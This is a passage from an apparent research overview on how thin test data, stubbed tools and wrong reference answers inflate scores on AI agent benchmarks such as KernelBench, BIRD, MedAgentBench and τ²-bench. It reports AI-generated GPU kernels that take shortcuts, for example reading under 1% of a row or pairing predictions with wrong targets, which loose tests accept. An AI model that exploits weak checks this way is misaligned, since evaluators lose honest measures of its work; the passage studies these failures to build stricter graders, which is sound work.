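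Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, used a form of mutation testing, planting known errors in working kernels. All ten faulty kernels are of a kind that a check with one fixed size and a loose tolerance accepts. Sarkar's stricter check, which varied the sizes and compared the outputs with a high-precision calculation, rejected all ten and accepted all 16 correct kernels.

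Tests caught some errors only at certain sizes. One faulty softmax kernel passed all ten tests on regular sizes, such as 256, but failed six of ten on irregular sizes, such as 3, that didn't fill the kernel's processing blocks. Because Sarkar chose the errors, the result shows which mistakes a weak test misses, but not how often models make them.

More varied inputs don't catch every shortcut either. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review 453 fast kernels that had passed on all four versions of the inputs. Both models flagged six, and a manual review confirmed that four of those were shortcuts. One of the four, written for a task that averages an error over about a billion pairs of predictions and targets, matched predictions with the wrong targets. The average still came out almost the same because the numbers were random.

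Another kernel computed running products along rows of 32,768 numbers. The inputs were between 0 and 1, so within about 150 steps the product became too small for the computer to represent and turned into zero. The kernel stopped there and left the rest of the row as zeros, having read less than 1% of it. Zhang and colleagues count this as a shortcut because a later infinite or undefined value would change the true answer. But stopping at zero is correct for ordinary numbers. The problem is the test data, which make the correct output almost entirely zeros.

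Zhang and colleagues' full set of corrections lowered GPT-5.5's mean speedup from 1.43 to 0.88. Most of the drop came from making the comparison fairer by letting PyTorch use a fast arithmetic mode that the original test had left off. Better inputs accounted for only a small part of the drop. They mattered most on single operations, where the extra tests alone reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.37 to 1.17.

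### The newer benchmarks

By late 2026, KernelBench had several successors. *KernelBenchX* (2026) has 176 tasks and runs them on six kinds of GPU. Nvidia's *SOL-ExecBench* applies many of the lessons about inputs. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) took its 235 problems from 124 real AI models and tested most of them on 16 input sizes each. For 78 problems, they wrote code to generate structured inputs, because random numbers would not resemble, say, the table that assigns words to different parts of a model. The grader rejects an output of all zeros unless the reference output is trivial too. Before release, the team also ran an AI agent on the candidate problems and dropped those where it found a loophole in the specification.

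Their score uses the physical limit directly. If T is the kernel's time, B the time of an already optimised baseline and L the limit, then

score = (B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. With a limit of 1 millisecond and a baseline of 3 milliseconds, a kernel that takes 2 milliseconds scores 2/3. No single task can dominate the average the way a speedup of 374 can. A time below the limit triggers an audit.

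Lin and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this defence. They calculate the limit from the tensors' sizes and ignore their values. If the data contain a pattern that lets a kernel skip half the work, the limit doesn't change, and the kernel can get a high score without triggering an audit.

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon agent system, built on Claude Opus 5.5, that by November 2026 had a kernel accepted as correct for all 235 problems in the benchmark. On the 209 problems with published results, its kernels were on average 4.4 times as fast as the baseline.

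Qu and colleagues added tests with unfamiliar input sizes and extreme values, which rejected some kernels that had passed on the official inputs. In one problem, the fastest early kernel used less precise arithmetic, and its errors grew with the size of the input. Repairing it cut the speedup from 5.7x to 4.2x, as measured on Amazon's machines, but the search continued from the repaired version and reached 15.2x.

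Benchmarks that ask agents to speed up whole software projects can also have inputs that barely test the agents' work. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined three such benchmarks. Each task comes with a reference patch, a code change meant to make the software faster. They reran 740 of these patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine and checked whether each patch still met its benchmark's own standard for a real improvement.

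| Benchmark | Tasks | Patches that met the standard in every run | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 411 | −56.04% |

SWE-Perf's improvements were too small to detect. Machine noise doesn't explain this, since its timings varied less between runs than those of the other two. Chen and colleagues suggest the choice of workload as one likely reason. SWE-Perf times a project's existing unit tests, which programmers usually write to check that code works, while the other two use workloads meant to test speed. If a test hardly runs the code that a patch improves, it takes about as long with a good patch as with an empty one.

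## Text-to-SQL: wrong queries that return the right rows

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. A text-to-SQL agent takes a question in ordinary words, such as "Which orders were for more than 15 euros?", and writes an SQL query to answer it. The usual grader runs the query on one database and checks the rows it returns. The grade depends on the data in that database, just as KernelBench's grade depends on its inputs. A wrong query passes if the database has no rows that make its result differ from the correct query's.

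### How the grader compares two queries

Each question comes with a reference query, usually written by a person. The grader runs the agent's query P and the reference query Q on a test database D. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, write the rule of BIRD, a popular text-to-SQL benchmark, in roughly this form:

score(P, Q, D) = 1 if P(D) and Q(D) contain the same set of rows, and 0 otherwise

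Execution accuracy is the average over all questions. Comparing results is fairer than comparing query text, because there are many ways to write the same query. But matching results only show that the two queries agree on D, and a company needs them to agree on its own database as the data changes.

Suppose the test database has three orders, for 10, 20 and 30 euros. The correct query selects amounts above 15 and returns the last two orders. A wrong query that selects amounts of 15 or more returns the same two. The queries would return different results only if the database had an order for exactly 15 euros, no matter how many other orders were added.

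This happens in BIRD. One question asks about districts where the average income exceeds 8,000 but is no more than 9,000. Tremante, He and colleagues (2026), in *SpotIt+*, describe two queries for it, one that includes a district at exactly 8,000 and one that doesn't. The incomes in the test database run from 8,110 to 12,541, so both queries return the same rows. (The reference query is the wrong one here.)

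More wrong queries pass when the correct result is empty. If no Norwegian customer spent over 1,000 euros, the correct query for such customers returns nothing, and so does one that misspells Norway or looks for 10,000 euros. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) warns that sparse test data lets many wrong queries pass this way. Osokin, Saparina and Yarullin (2022), in *Searching for Better Database Queries in the Outputs of Semantic Parsers*, measured this risk in several older datasets and found that in one of them, Yelp, only 36.5% of the reference queries gave a non-empty result on the original database.

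A lack of duplicates can also hide errors. If every customer ordered once in May, counting May's orders gives the right number of customers. If a customer orders twice, the query needs the SQL keyword DISTINCT, which removes repeats. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a real case in which a query omitted a required DISTINCT but returned the right result because the benchmark's database had no duplicate values. BIRD's rule compares results as sets, which ignores repeated rows. Under this rule, no test data can expose a query whose only fault is listing the same row twice.

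### Measuring thin data with mutation testing

An evaluator can check for this problem before running any agent by using mutation testing, as Sarkar did with GPU kernels. Here the planted errors are small wrong variants of the reference query, called mutants, and the score is

mutation score = (mutants that give a different result) / (all mutants)

For the query "amount above 15", five mutants might be "15 or more", "above 14", "above 16", "below 15" and a query with no condition. With orders for 10, 20 and 30 euros, only the last two return different rows from the original query, so the score is 2/5. Adding an order for 15 euros also distinguishes "15 or more" and "above 14", and adding one for 16 euros distinguishes "above 16".

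Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, turned this idea into a grading method. They applied it to the 1,034 development questions of Spider, an earlier benchmark. Their method has four steps:

1. **Make neighbouring queries.** A program changes one thing in the reference query, such as a number, a piece of text, a comparison sign or a column name, or deletes part of it. Each query got 94 neighbours on average. Two changes at once could cancel out, since "above 34" and "35 or more" mean the same for whole numbers.
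2. **Generate random databases.** The program fills the tables with random values but keeps the links between them. If a table of people refers to a table of states, it fills in the states first. A random number from the full range of about 2⁶⁴ values would almost never be 34, so the program also mixes in the reference query's own values and close variants, such as 34 and 35.
3. **Keep a small set.** The program looks at the databases one at a time. It keeps one only if it separates a neighbour from the reference query that none of the databases already kept could separate.
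4. **Grade on the whole set.** A query passes only if it gives the same result as the reference query on every database kept. The share that passes is the test-suite accuracy.

Spider's original databases, one per query, failed to separate 5% of the neighbours from their reference queries. With 1,000 random databases for each set of tables, the method separated more than 99%. Most of the remaining neighbours meant the same as the reference query, so no data could have separated them. A few were wrong but hard to catch. For example, only a database containing a dog of exactly average age can separate "younger than the average dog" from "no older than the average dog".

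Zhong and colleagues also regraded the queries of 21 systems from Spider's leaderboard. On average, accuracy on one database was 6.5 percentage points higher than test-suite accuracy, and the gap was 11 points on the hardest questions. The stricter test was still practical, since running all the reference queries took 75 minutes on one processor instead of about one minute.

A large database can still fail to separate wrong queries from correct ones. Osokin and colleagues made their own neighbour queries for Academic, another older dataset, and its original 4.33-gigabyte database separated only 5.5% of them from the reference queries. An average of 2.3 generated databases per query, with at most 100 rows in each table, separated 95.2%. Part of the improvement came from making sure, where possible, that the reference query returned something on at least one database.

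### Searching for a query that passes

If wrong queries can pass by accident, a search for passing queries will find more of them. In the 2022 experiment, Osokin and colleagues tested T5-3B, a language model fine-tuned on Spider, on 451 questions from Spider's development set. The model normally gives its single most likely query, but here a program went through up to 800 candidates and took the first whose result on one database was correct. The researchers repeated this with another model, SQ-QDMR.

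| Model | Query taken | Accuracy on one database | Test-suite accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | The model's normal output | 77.0% | 72.2% |
| T5-3B | The first to pass on one database | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| SQ-QDMR | The model's normal output | 80.4% | 72.5% |
| SQ-QDMR | The first to pass on one database | 98.0% | 84.0% |

The search found many queries that were really correct, but the gap between the two accuracies also grew, from 4.8 to 7.5 points for T5-3B and from 7.9 to 14 points for SQ-QDMR.

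The reason is easiest to see on a hard question. Suppose 2% of a model's candidates are right, and another 2% are wrong but happen to return the right rows. A single attempt passes wrongly 2% of the time. A search through hundreds of candidates nearly always ends in a pass, and half of those passes are wrong. In general, if c is the share of correct candidates and f the share that pass by accident, then

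share of passes that are wrong = f / (c + f)

The search replaces failures with passes without making any individual query worse, but on the hardest questions, where c is small, many of the new passes are accidental. When the program instead searched for a query that passed the whole test suite, T5-3B's test-suite accuracy rose to 90.1%.

An agent taking a benchmark doesn't know the correct result, so it can't run this search. But training that rewards a model for passing applies the same selection, as do developers who keep whichever version of an agent scores best. Zhong and colleagues expected researchers to optimise for their metric too, and advised rechecking it later. These models are far behind current ones, so their scores are weak evidence about today's agents, but the formula applies to any model.

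### Formal checks of current benchmarks

Most graders still use fixed databases. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) calls execution accuracy the dominant approach. According to Klopfenstein and colleagues, BIRD and Spider 2.0 work this way. BIRD-Interact does too, and it lets the agent ask the user questions before settling on a query.

SpotIt, the tool built by Klopfenstein and colleagues, uses a solver rather than random data to find differences between queries. It translates both queries into logical formulas, and the solver looks for a small database on which their results differ. For "id above 1" and "id above 2", the solver finds a table with a single row whose id is 2. SpotIt then runs both queries on that database to confirm the difference. If the solver finds nothing, the queries agree on every database up to the size limit, which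 was five rows per table. SpotIt can therefore miss errors that only appear in larger databases. For example, Osokin and colleagues mention a query for years with at least 50 concerts, and a table of five concerts can't show whether "at least 50" should have been "more than 50".

Klopfenstein and colleagues ran SpotIt on ten systems' answers to 1,533 BIRD questions, and the systems' accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points. The top system, CSC-32B, fell from 71.3% to 58.8%, and to 57.8% when the researchers also reused databases that had exposed differences in other systems' queries. Altogether, 207 of its passing queries differed from the reference. Small databases exposed most of the differences, and allowing more than three rows per table revealed few new ones.

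The same problem appeared in Spider 2.0, which has longer queries and larger databases. On 135 of its questions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 42.2% to 36.3%, although SpotIt could analyse only about half of the model's passing queries. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that falls between random data and formal proof. It works through each step of a query and generates rows that make the query behave in different ways, such as rows that a join matches and rows that it doesn't. It handled up to 40% more pairs of queries than the formal tools.

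Thin data probably inflated CSC-32B's score by much less than 13.5 points. Klopfenstein and colleagues checked 50 of its 207 mismatches by hand and found that the agent's query was wrong in 26% of them, the question was ambiguous in another 10%, and the reference query was wrong in more than half. If the sample is typical, about 54 of the 207 queries were wrong but passed because the data was thin, or 3.5% of all questions.

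One of the real errors resembles the email test with two Danas. The agent had to find the college of a person named Katy with a particular major, but its query searched only for the name. The query returned the right college only because the data had no other Katy at a different college.

In another case, the reference query was wrong. The question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, and the data mark normal results with either of two symbols. The reference query mistakenly excludes only one of them. BIRD's database has too little data to expose the mistake, so both the reference and the correct query return the same birthday, and agents that wrote the correct query passed. Adding a patient with the second symbol, without correcting the reference, would make those agents fail.

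### Audits of the reference answers

Thin data and wrong references therefore need separate repairs. New rows can expose an agent's wrong query, but somebody has to read the question to notice a wrong reference. Mutation testing treats the reference as correct, though its results can hint at a mistake. One of Spider's reference queries selected cities with a population between 160,000 and 90,000, which matches no city because the lower limit is above the upper one. A neighbour query with a different upper limit also returned nothing on every database, which led Zhong and colleagues to the mistake.

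Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the reference queries directly in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. An AI agent checked each example using its database, then SQL experts reviewed every example it flagged and looked for similar errors elsewhere. They found errors in 52.8% of the 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from BIRD's development set, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries. The Spider figure is for the queries as of August 2025, before Spider's developers updated them that October.

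These figures include ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries. One Spider 2.0 query swapped longitude and latitude. A BIRD query answered a question about enrolment in grades 1 to 12 with a figure that included kindergarten. Richer data would not correct either query. Jin and colleagues found that Mini-Dev's databases had fewer rows than those of the full development set, so they used the fuller databases for the audit.

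They then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and tested 16 agents on the original and corrected versions. The agent CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. SpotIt, which kept BIRD's references, had placed a version of CHESS ninth of ten. The agents' ranking on the uncorrected sample closely matched their ranking on the full development set, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 means the same order). The correlation between the corrected sample and the full set was only 0.32. A sample of 100 is small, but the result suggests that BIRD's leaderboard partly ranks agents by how well they match its mistakes.

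### Rows that would never occur

A generated database can also separate queries that would return the same rows on any real data. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a table of basketball games with both teams' scores and a column that records whether team A won. A query can find team A's wins by comparing the scores or by reading that column. A random database might include a game that team A won with the lower score, and the grader would then reject a query that works on every real game.

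Tremante and colleagues found such cases in BIRD. Two queries for the average of a football team's "build up play speed" differed only in how they treated missing values. Every speed is present in BIRD's data, so both queries return the same average there. SpotIt told them apart with a table in which one speed was missing and the other was −2.

SpotIt+, the revised tool, learns rules from the benchmark's own database, such as which values a column can take and whether it is ever empty. Applying these rules strictly would bring back the original problem. The district incomes start at 8,110, so a strict rule would forbid the income of 8,000 that separates the two queries. A language model therefore reviews each rule and loosens or drops those that seem to reflect only the sample. In this newer test, CSC-32B scored 60.1% when any database was allowed and 63.4% when databases had to follow the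 reviewed rules. About three of the 11 points it had lost therefore depended on rows that the rules excluded.

Some of these decisions are debatable. Every racing driver in BIRD's data has a nationality, but the language model didn't classify this as a general rule, so SpotIt+ still separates two queries using a driver without one. That is fair if the company's real table could be missing a nationality. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) leave the choice to the evaluator. Their interactive version of ParSEval can grade the same queries with or without missing values, and with or without counting duplicate rows, and it shows the database that exposed each failure.

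## MedAgentBench: tools that report success and change nothing

MedAgentBench tests agents on a simulated hospital record system. It has plenty of data, with 785,207 records for 100 patients, but its tool for changing those records is a stub. When an agent orders a drug, the tool returns a success message without changing any record, and the grader scores the agent's request.

### One order, from request to grade

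A team at Stanford University released MedAgentBench in 2025. Physicians wrote its 300 tasks. In half of them, the agent has to find information in medical records. The other half may require an action, such as ordering a blood test. The records are on a server that uses FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. The agent sends a GET request to read records and a POST request to create one.

Stanford ML Group's *What is MedAgentBench?* lists early scores, including 85.33% on the information tasks and 54.00% on the action tasks for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues later reached 91% overall by giving GPT-4.1 better tools and instructions. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports 94% for a model trained for health care.

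In one type of task, the agent checks a patient's potassium level and, if it is below 3.5, orders 10 units of potassium for every 0.1 of the shortfall. Suppose the latest level is 3.2:

1. The agent sends a GET request, and the server returns 3.2.
2. The agent works out a dose of 30 units and sends a POST request with the patient's number, the drug's code and the dose.
3. The benchmark's code checks that the order is in a readable data format. It doesn't pass the order to the server.
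4. The agent receives the reply "POST request accepted and executed successfully".
5. The grader looks in the transcript for POST requests that received this reply and checks their contents. It accepts an order for 30 units of the right drug for the right patient.

The patient's medication list stays the same after the tool reports success. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) confirmed that test and referral orders aren't saved either. Their agents sent 189 of these orders over 1,000 runs, and the server held none of them afterwards.

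The benchmark's paper discloses that only GET requests reach the server, because the server takes about 90 seconds to start, and that the code reports success for any POST request in a readable format. If the server saved orders, the developers would have to restore it between tasks. Restarting it for the 150 action tasks, run one at a time, would take nearly four hours. The paper also accurately describes the grading as a check on the contents of the requests.

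In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) make a narrower objection. Nothing the agent reads reveals that the server won't save its orders, and the reply to each order reports success. The grader treats that reply as evidence that the agent acted. The action score therefore measures whether the agent wrote the right order, though the project page lists "execution of tasks" in health records among the abilities tested.

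### What a correct request shows

Whether an agent writes the right order is still worth measuring, and the grader measures it fairly well. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted one error, such as the wrong patient or a tenfold dose, in each of 416 copies of correct runs. The grader rejected 91% of them. But it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent placed an order without first looking up the required laboratory result. Among 587 unaltered runs that passed, Ghafouri found nine in which the agent rightly ordered nothing but had never checked the result that justified this, much as the null agent passes τ-bench's refusal tasks by doing nothing.

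The false success message can also hide a mistake from the agent. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that their agents sent orders to two different addresses on the server. When the researchers submitted the same order to each address, the server created it at one and rejected it at the other. MedAgentBench reports success for both, so an agent that uses the wrong address has no reason to correct it. However, none of the 251 passing runs used an address that the server would reject, so this mistake didn't inflate the scores. The experiment covered only two small models.

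Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend returning the server's real rejections, since a rejected order leaves nothing to undo. An evaluator would still need a way to check orders without saving the valid ones, or a way to remove them afterwards.

### How the contract audit works

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* describes an audit of tools in four benchmarks, which its authors reported to three of the development teams in September 2026. They treat what a tool advertises to the agent as a contract and test whether the tool keeps it. One example comes from the telecom section of τ²-bench, where Barres and Dong gave the agent a tool for adding mobile data to a customer's phone line:

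1. **Write the condition.** The tool's documentation requires the line to be active. The auditors turn this into a condition that a program can check, and specify that if the line isn't active, the tool must return an error and change nothing. They cite the line of documentation behind the condition.
2. **Record the state.** The checking program starts a fresh copy of the environment and saves its contents.
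3. **Call the tool.** The program searches the saved data for a case that breaks the condition. It finds customer C1003, whose line L1009 is suspended, and requests 40 gigabytes for that line.
4. **Compare the state afterwards.** The line's added data has risen from 0 to 40 gigabytes, an $80 bill has appeared, and the tool has reported success. The program records a violation.
5. **Read the code.** A person confirms the fault. The code that should refuse inactive lines is there, but a programmer had disabled it.

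The program also makes ordinary calls that should succeed, and sets of calls that differ in one input, to see whether that input affects the result. Bellibatlu and colleagues define six classes of defect:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success, but the advertised change didn't happen | MedAgentBench's orders |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool acts when its documentation requires it to refuse | Adding data to a suspended line |
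| Ignored argument | An input that should affect the result makes no difference to the stored data | A car-rental tool that doesn't store the end time of the rental |
| Partial effect | The tool makes some of the advertised changes and not others | Cancelling a flight booking without releasing the seats |
| Invariant break | A series of permitted calls produces a state that should be impossible | A flight with −1 free seats (hypothetical) |
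| Reset leak | A reset doesn't restore the initial state | An earlier agent's booking is still there in the next run (hypothetical) |

The auditors found no cases of the last two classes in the benchmarks. They read MedAgentBench's code by hand because they hadn't connected their checking program to it.

### What the audit found

The main audit covered 34 tools meant to change the environment's state: 3 in MedAgentBench, 19 in τ²-bench, 7 in AgentDojo and 5 in MM-ToolSandbox. AgentDojo tests whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in their data, and MM-ToolSandbox tests tool use with images as well as text. Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed defects in seven tools and a fault in one grader, MedAgentBench's, which relies on the success message.

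They found seven of these eight problems by reading code and the eighth with a program that scans code without running it. Comparing states confirmed problems they already knew about. They chose some of the tools because of known defects, so seven defects in 34 tools is not an estimate of how common such defects are.

A further test of 12 AgentDojo tools, chosen before anyone had audited them, is better evidence that the method can discover defects. It found one that nobody had flagged. According to the documentation, cancelling a calendar event removes it from the calendar, but the event still appears in searches and daily listings. Of AgentDojo's 25 state-changing tools, at least five don't work as documented.

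The auditors returned to τ²-bench's telecom tasks to test whether a tool defect can change a grade. Of the 2,285 tasks in the full file, 1,120 have a reference solution that adds data to a line. The auditors altered each of these solutions to suspend the line, add the data and then reactivate the line. The grader passed all 1,120 altered solutions with the original tool and failed all of them with the repaired tool, which refuses to add data to a suspended line.

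This proves that the grader can reward a forbidden action, but the number makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The auditors built one such path for every suitable task, and all 1,120 reference solutions make the same call to add data, so this is close to repeating one experiment. The altered solutions are also fixed lists of calls, whereas a real agent that got an error from the repaired tool could reactivate the line and try again.

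### Why no effect on published scores follows

None of the original reference solutions adds data to an inactive line, so none of them triggers the defect. Agents might take other paths, but the auditors had no recorded agent runs to check, so they don't know how often an agent would add data to a suspended line.

The reference solutions don't trigger τ²-bench's other confirmed defect either. When an agent books a flight and then cancels it, the tool fails to release the seats, but no reference solution cancels a booking made during the same task. The airline grader would have trouble detecting this defect anyway. It produces the expected final database by running the reference actions through the same faulty tool, so the same seats would be missing from both databases. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that any defect changed a published score.

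The checking program also misses a lot. The auditors planted 51 errors in real tools, and the program detected 11 and missed 33. It crashed or couldn't reach a verdict on the other seven. In 29 of the 33 misses, a written condition covered the planted error, but none of the program's calls made the tool behave differently. (Some of the planted errors may have had no effect at all.)

A tool that passes the audit may still be faulty, because the test data may lack the case that would expose the fault. Text-to-SQL databases have a similar problem, since a grader can't tell "above 15" from "15 or more" without an order for exactly 15 euros. The audit could test the phone tool only because τ²-bench's data included a suspended line. On τ²-bench, the program couldn't evaluate 96 of 180 conditions, because no call produced the state it needed to examine.

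False alarms were less of a problem. All 25 flags the program raised on planted errors were correct, but it also flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look like defects. In one, the call set a booking's number of bags to the number it already had, so the database correctly stayed the same.

### When is a simplification harmless?

Every simulated environment leaves something out, so the auditors needed a rule for what counts as a defect. They propose that a simplification is harmless exactly when the agent can learn of it from the tool's description or messages. A note in a paper or a code comment doesn't count, because the agent never sees it. Developers can fix a mismatch between a tool and its description by changing either one.

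For the phone tool, changing the description would be enough. A simulated phone company can sell data for suspended lines if its policy allows it, so once the documentation no longer forbids this, an agent that adds data to a suspended line has made no mistake.

MedAgentBench could change its reply to "Order received. This test does not save orders." At present, an agent that searches for its order afterwards finds nothing and might reasonably send the order again. With the new reply, it would know why the order was missing. But it still couldn't check that the right order was on the patient's record, so the test would still not measure whether the agent can verify its own work.

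The rule is also too strict in some cases. The agent in τ²-bench isn't told that cancelled seats stay unavailable, but this is harmless in a task where nobody needs those seats. It would matter if someone added a task in which another customer wants to book them.

So an evaluator should also ask whether the ability being measured depends on the missing part. *ClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on live websites, deliberately blocks the final request that would place an order or send an application. This is a sensible way to measure whether an agent can navigate a real website and fill in the right details, since a real purchase may be impossible to undo, but it would be a poor way to measure whether the agent notices that its purchase failed.

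### Checking and recovering from a failed write

*ClawEnvKit* (2026) argues that an agent needs the same skills for an imitation email service as for the real one if both accept the same requests and return replies in the same form. Its imitation services also return errors on 25% of calls to test whether agents can recover. The argument is convincing for choosing a tool and filling in its inputs, but weaker for recovery, because the right response to an error depends on what happened in the service.

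Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a tool call as

(a, r, S, S′)

where a is the action, r the reply, S the state before the call and S′ the state after it. An agent can rely on the reply if r correctly reports the change from S to S′. A timeout can break this link. The server may save an order and then lose the connection before it can confirm, so the agent sees an error, sends the order again and creates a duplicate. The safer approach is to check the state before retrying. In MedAgentBench, S′ always equals S for a write, even when r reports success, so there is nothing for the agent to check.

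Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, tested this ability by running MedAgentBench tasks on a server that does save orders. They introduced several kinds of faults, including two timeouts that look identical to the agent. In one, the server had saved the order before the timeout, and in the other it hadn't. The agent can tell them apart only by checking the patient's record.

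With its reasoning mode on, the small model Qwen3-8B completed 87.8% of tasks when there were no faults and 44.8% when there were. In the 60 tests where the server had saved the order before the timeout, the model created five duplicate orders. When a program automatically retried failed requests, there were 51 duplicates. There were none with MedGuard, a program that compares the patient's record before and after the order and retries only if no matching order has appeared. But MedGuard depends on new records appearing immediately. When Zhan and colleagues temporarily hid the saved order, all four models they tested with MedGuard failed all 60 tests.

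To test these skills, the environment must keep track of what the agent changes. *LiveClawBench* (2026) criticises imitation services that handle each request in isolation and instead grades the final state of working applications. *ClawsBench* (2026) compares its imitation services with responses recorded from real accounts, including the side effects of each change.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes some of MedAgentBench's developers, gives each task its own FHIR server, so orders from one task can't affect the next. The server saves the orders, and the grader checks for them there. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the 100 tasks. That is far below recent MedAgentBench scores, but PhysicianBench's tasks are also much longer, averaging 27 tool calls, so the gap doesn't show how much difficulty comes from having to save orders.

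## Toolathlon: how much data the agent must search

Even when all of an environment's tools work, a task can be trivial because the agent has almost nothing to search. Suppose the online shop tells its agent to pay the final invoice from the kettle supplier. In one test, the folder holds only that invoice, so the agent opens it and pays. In another, the instruction is the same but the folder holds ten invoices, including two drafts, a version labelled "final", a later correction that replaced it, and several bills from a firm with almost the same name.

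*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison. A folder with ten files, some useful and some unrelated, is harder to work in than a folder with one, even if the task descriptions are nearly identical. The paper's benchmark, Toolathlon, puts agents in fuller environments than most earlier tests did.

### What an agent can skip when there is one file

An agent with only one invoice doesn't have to search for it, just as the agent didn't have to search the mailbox that held only Dana's message. It also doesn't have to notice that the correction replaced the "final" version, check which firm sent the bill, or keep the details of ten documents apart.

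Suppose an agent can identify the right invoice in a share a of cases and otherwise picks at random from n candidates. Its chance of picking the right one is

a + (1 − a) / n

With n = 1, every agent gets 100%. With n = 10, an agent that can never identify the right file gets 10%, and one that can identify it 90% of the time gets 91%.

Here n counts only the files that an agent might mistake for the right one. Adding 5,000 product photos to the folder leaves n at ten, but it makes the folder listing very long, which is a separate difficulty.

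### How Toolathlon fills its environments

Toolathlon has 108 tasks and covers 32 applications with 604 tools. In one task, the agent must find homework submissions in a mailbox, run each attached Python program and enter a grade of 10 or 0 in Canvas, a course management system. If a student submitted more than once, the latest submission counts. In a course with one student and one email, that rule would never matter. Toolathlon's courses have dozens of students, and its online shops have hundreds of products.

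Loading this much data into a commercial service is awkward. A realistic Gmail inbox would require hundreds of Google accounts to send the emails, and evaluators would have to reset the inbox before every run. Li and colleagues therefore run open-source email, course-management and online-store software on local machines, where scripts clear the old data and load the new. Building a task took a graduate student four to six hours on average, and each round of checking took about five hours.

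In Toolathlon, 72 of the 108 tasks (67%) start from a prepared state. The other 36 don't necessarily lack data, since the benchmark also uses live public sources such as train timetables.

Li and colleagues write that most existing benchmarks start from empty or oversimplified states. Their table of 14 other benchmarks only weakly supports this. It lists eight that set up an initial state, two that do so for a small share of their tasks, and four that don't. But the table records only whether a benchmark loads any data, not how much, so τ-bench gets the same tick as Toolathlon, and so would a benchmark that loaded a mailbox with one message.

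### What the low scores can show

When Toolathlon came out in 2025, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks. By March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led the project's leaderboard, *The Tool Decathlon*, with 54.6%. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score is probably higher now.

Toolathlon's tasks are harder in ways other than having fuller data, so the low launch score may not be due to the data alone. Most tasks involve several applications, and the instructions are deliberately vague. In one task, the agent has to update a company's records of job candidates. It must work out the format from existing entries and find out for itself which positions are still open. An agent could get either step wrong even if the records held only one candidate.

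Depending on the model, about 15% to 35% of the recorded runs included a tool result too long to show in full, such as a listing of an entire database. Most models succeeded less often in those runs, although the tasks were often logically simple, such as comparing prices. However, an agent partly controls how long its results are. A weak agent may list a whole database where a better one would filter it, so poor work can lead to long results as well as result from them.

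Some failures depend directly on the amount of data. One task required the agent to go through the work of more than ten developers and add their new tasks to a tracker. The tracker should have ended up with 116 rows, but Claude Sonnet 4 left it with 91. In another task, Grok Code Fast 1 had to analyse pop singles for each year of the 1940s. It finished 1940, wrote that the same steps would work for the other years, and stopped. It might have passed if the task had covered only 1940.

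The agent has to process the extra records in these two tasks, whereas it has to ignore the wrong invoices. If an agent handles each required record correctly with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all m records right with probability qᵐ. An agent that is 99% reliable on each record completes a five-record task 95% of the time and a 116-record task 31% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real mistakes tend to cluster, as when an agent never opens a folder. Still, an evaluator who cuts the required records from 116 to five makes the task much easier, even if all the distractors remain.

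### Runs that change only the data

The best way to measure the effect of the data is to run each task twice, changing only the initial state and keeping the same instruction, model, tools and grader. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks in sparse environments and 60 of the same 100 in full ones. The vagueness of the instructions and the number of applications are the same in both sets of runs, so they can't have caused the gap. The gap could still be due to chance, which is a reason to repeat the runs.

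The evaluator also has to check that the task is still solvable after adding data. If a second invoice shows a different total and nothing indicates which one is valid, even a careful agent can only guess. The fuller test then lacks task validity because an agent with the required skill can fail it.

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *DuMateBench*. They rebuilt 200 tasks from anonymised user sessions on DuMate, a commercial agent platform, including the files in each user's workspace at the time. In the normal condition, one of four, the workspace contains only its original clutter. In the other three, a program adds distractors such as backups, old versions, duplicated text, conflicting values and corrupted content, but leaves the necessary inputs intact.

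The low level affects about 35% of the files, up to three; the medium level affects about 65%, up to six; and the high level affects all of them, up to ten. In a workspace with 50 files, the high level therefore affects only ten. The program also creates more distractors per file at the higher levels.

Five agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, ran the tasks. Their scores combine fixed checks (30%) with a language model's rating of the finished documents (70%), so a loss of 20 points doesn't mean the agent failed 20% more tasks.

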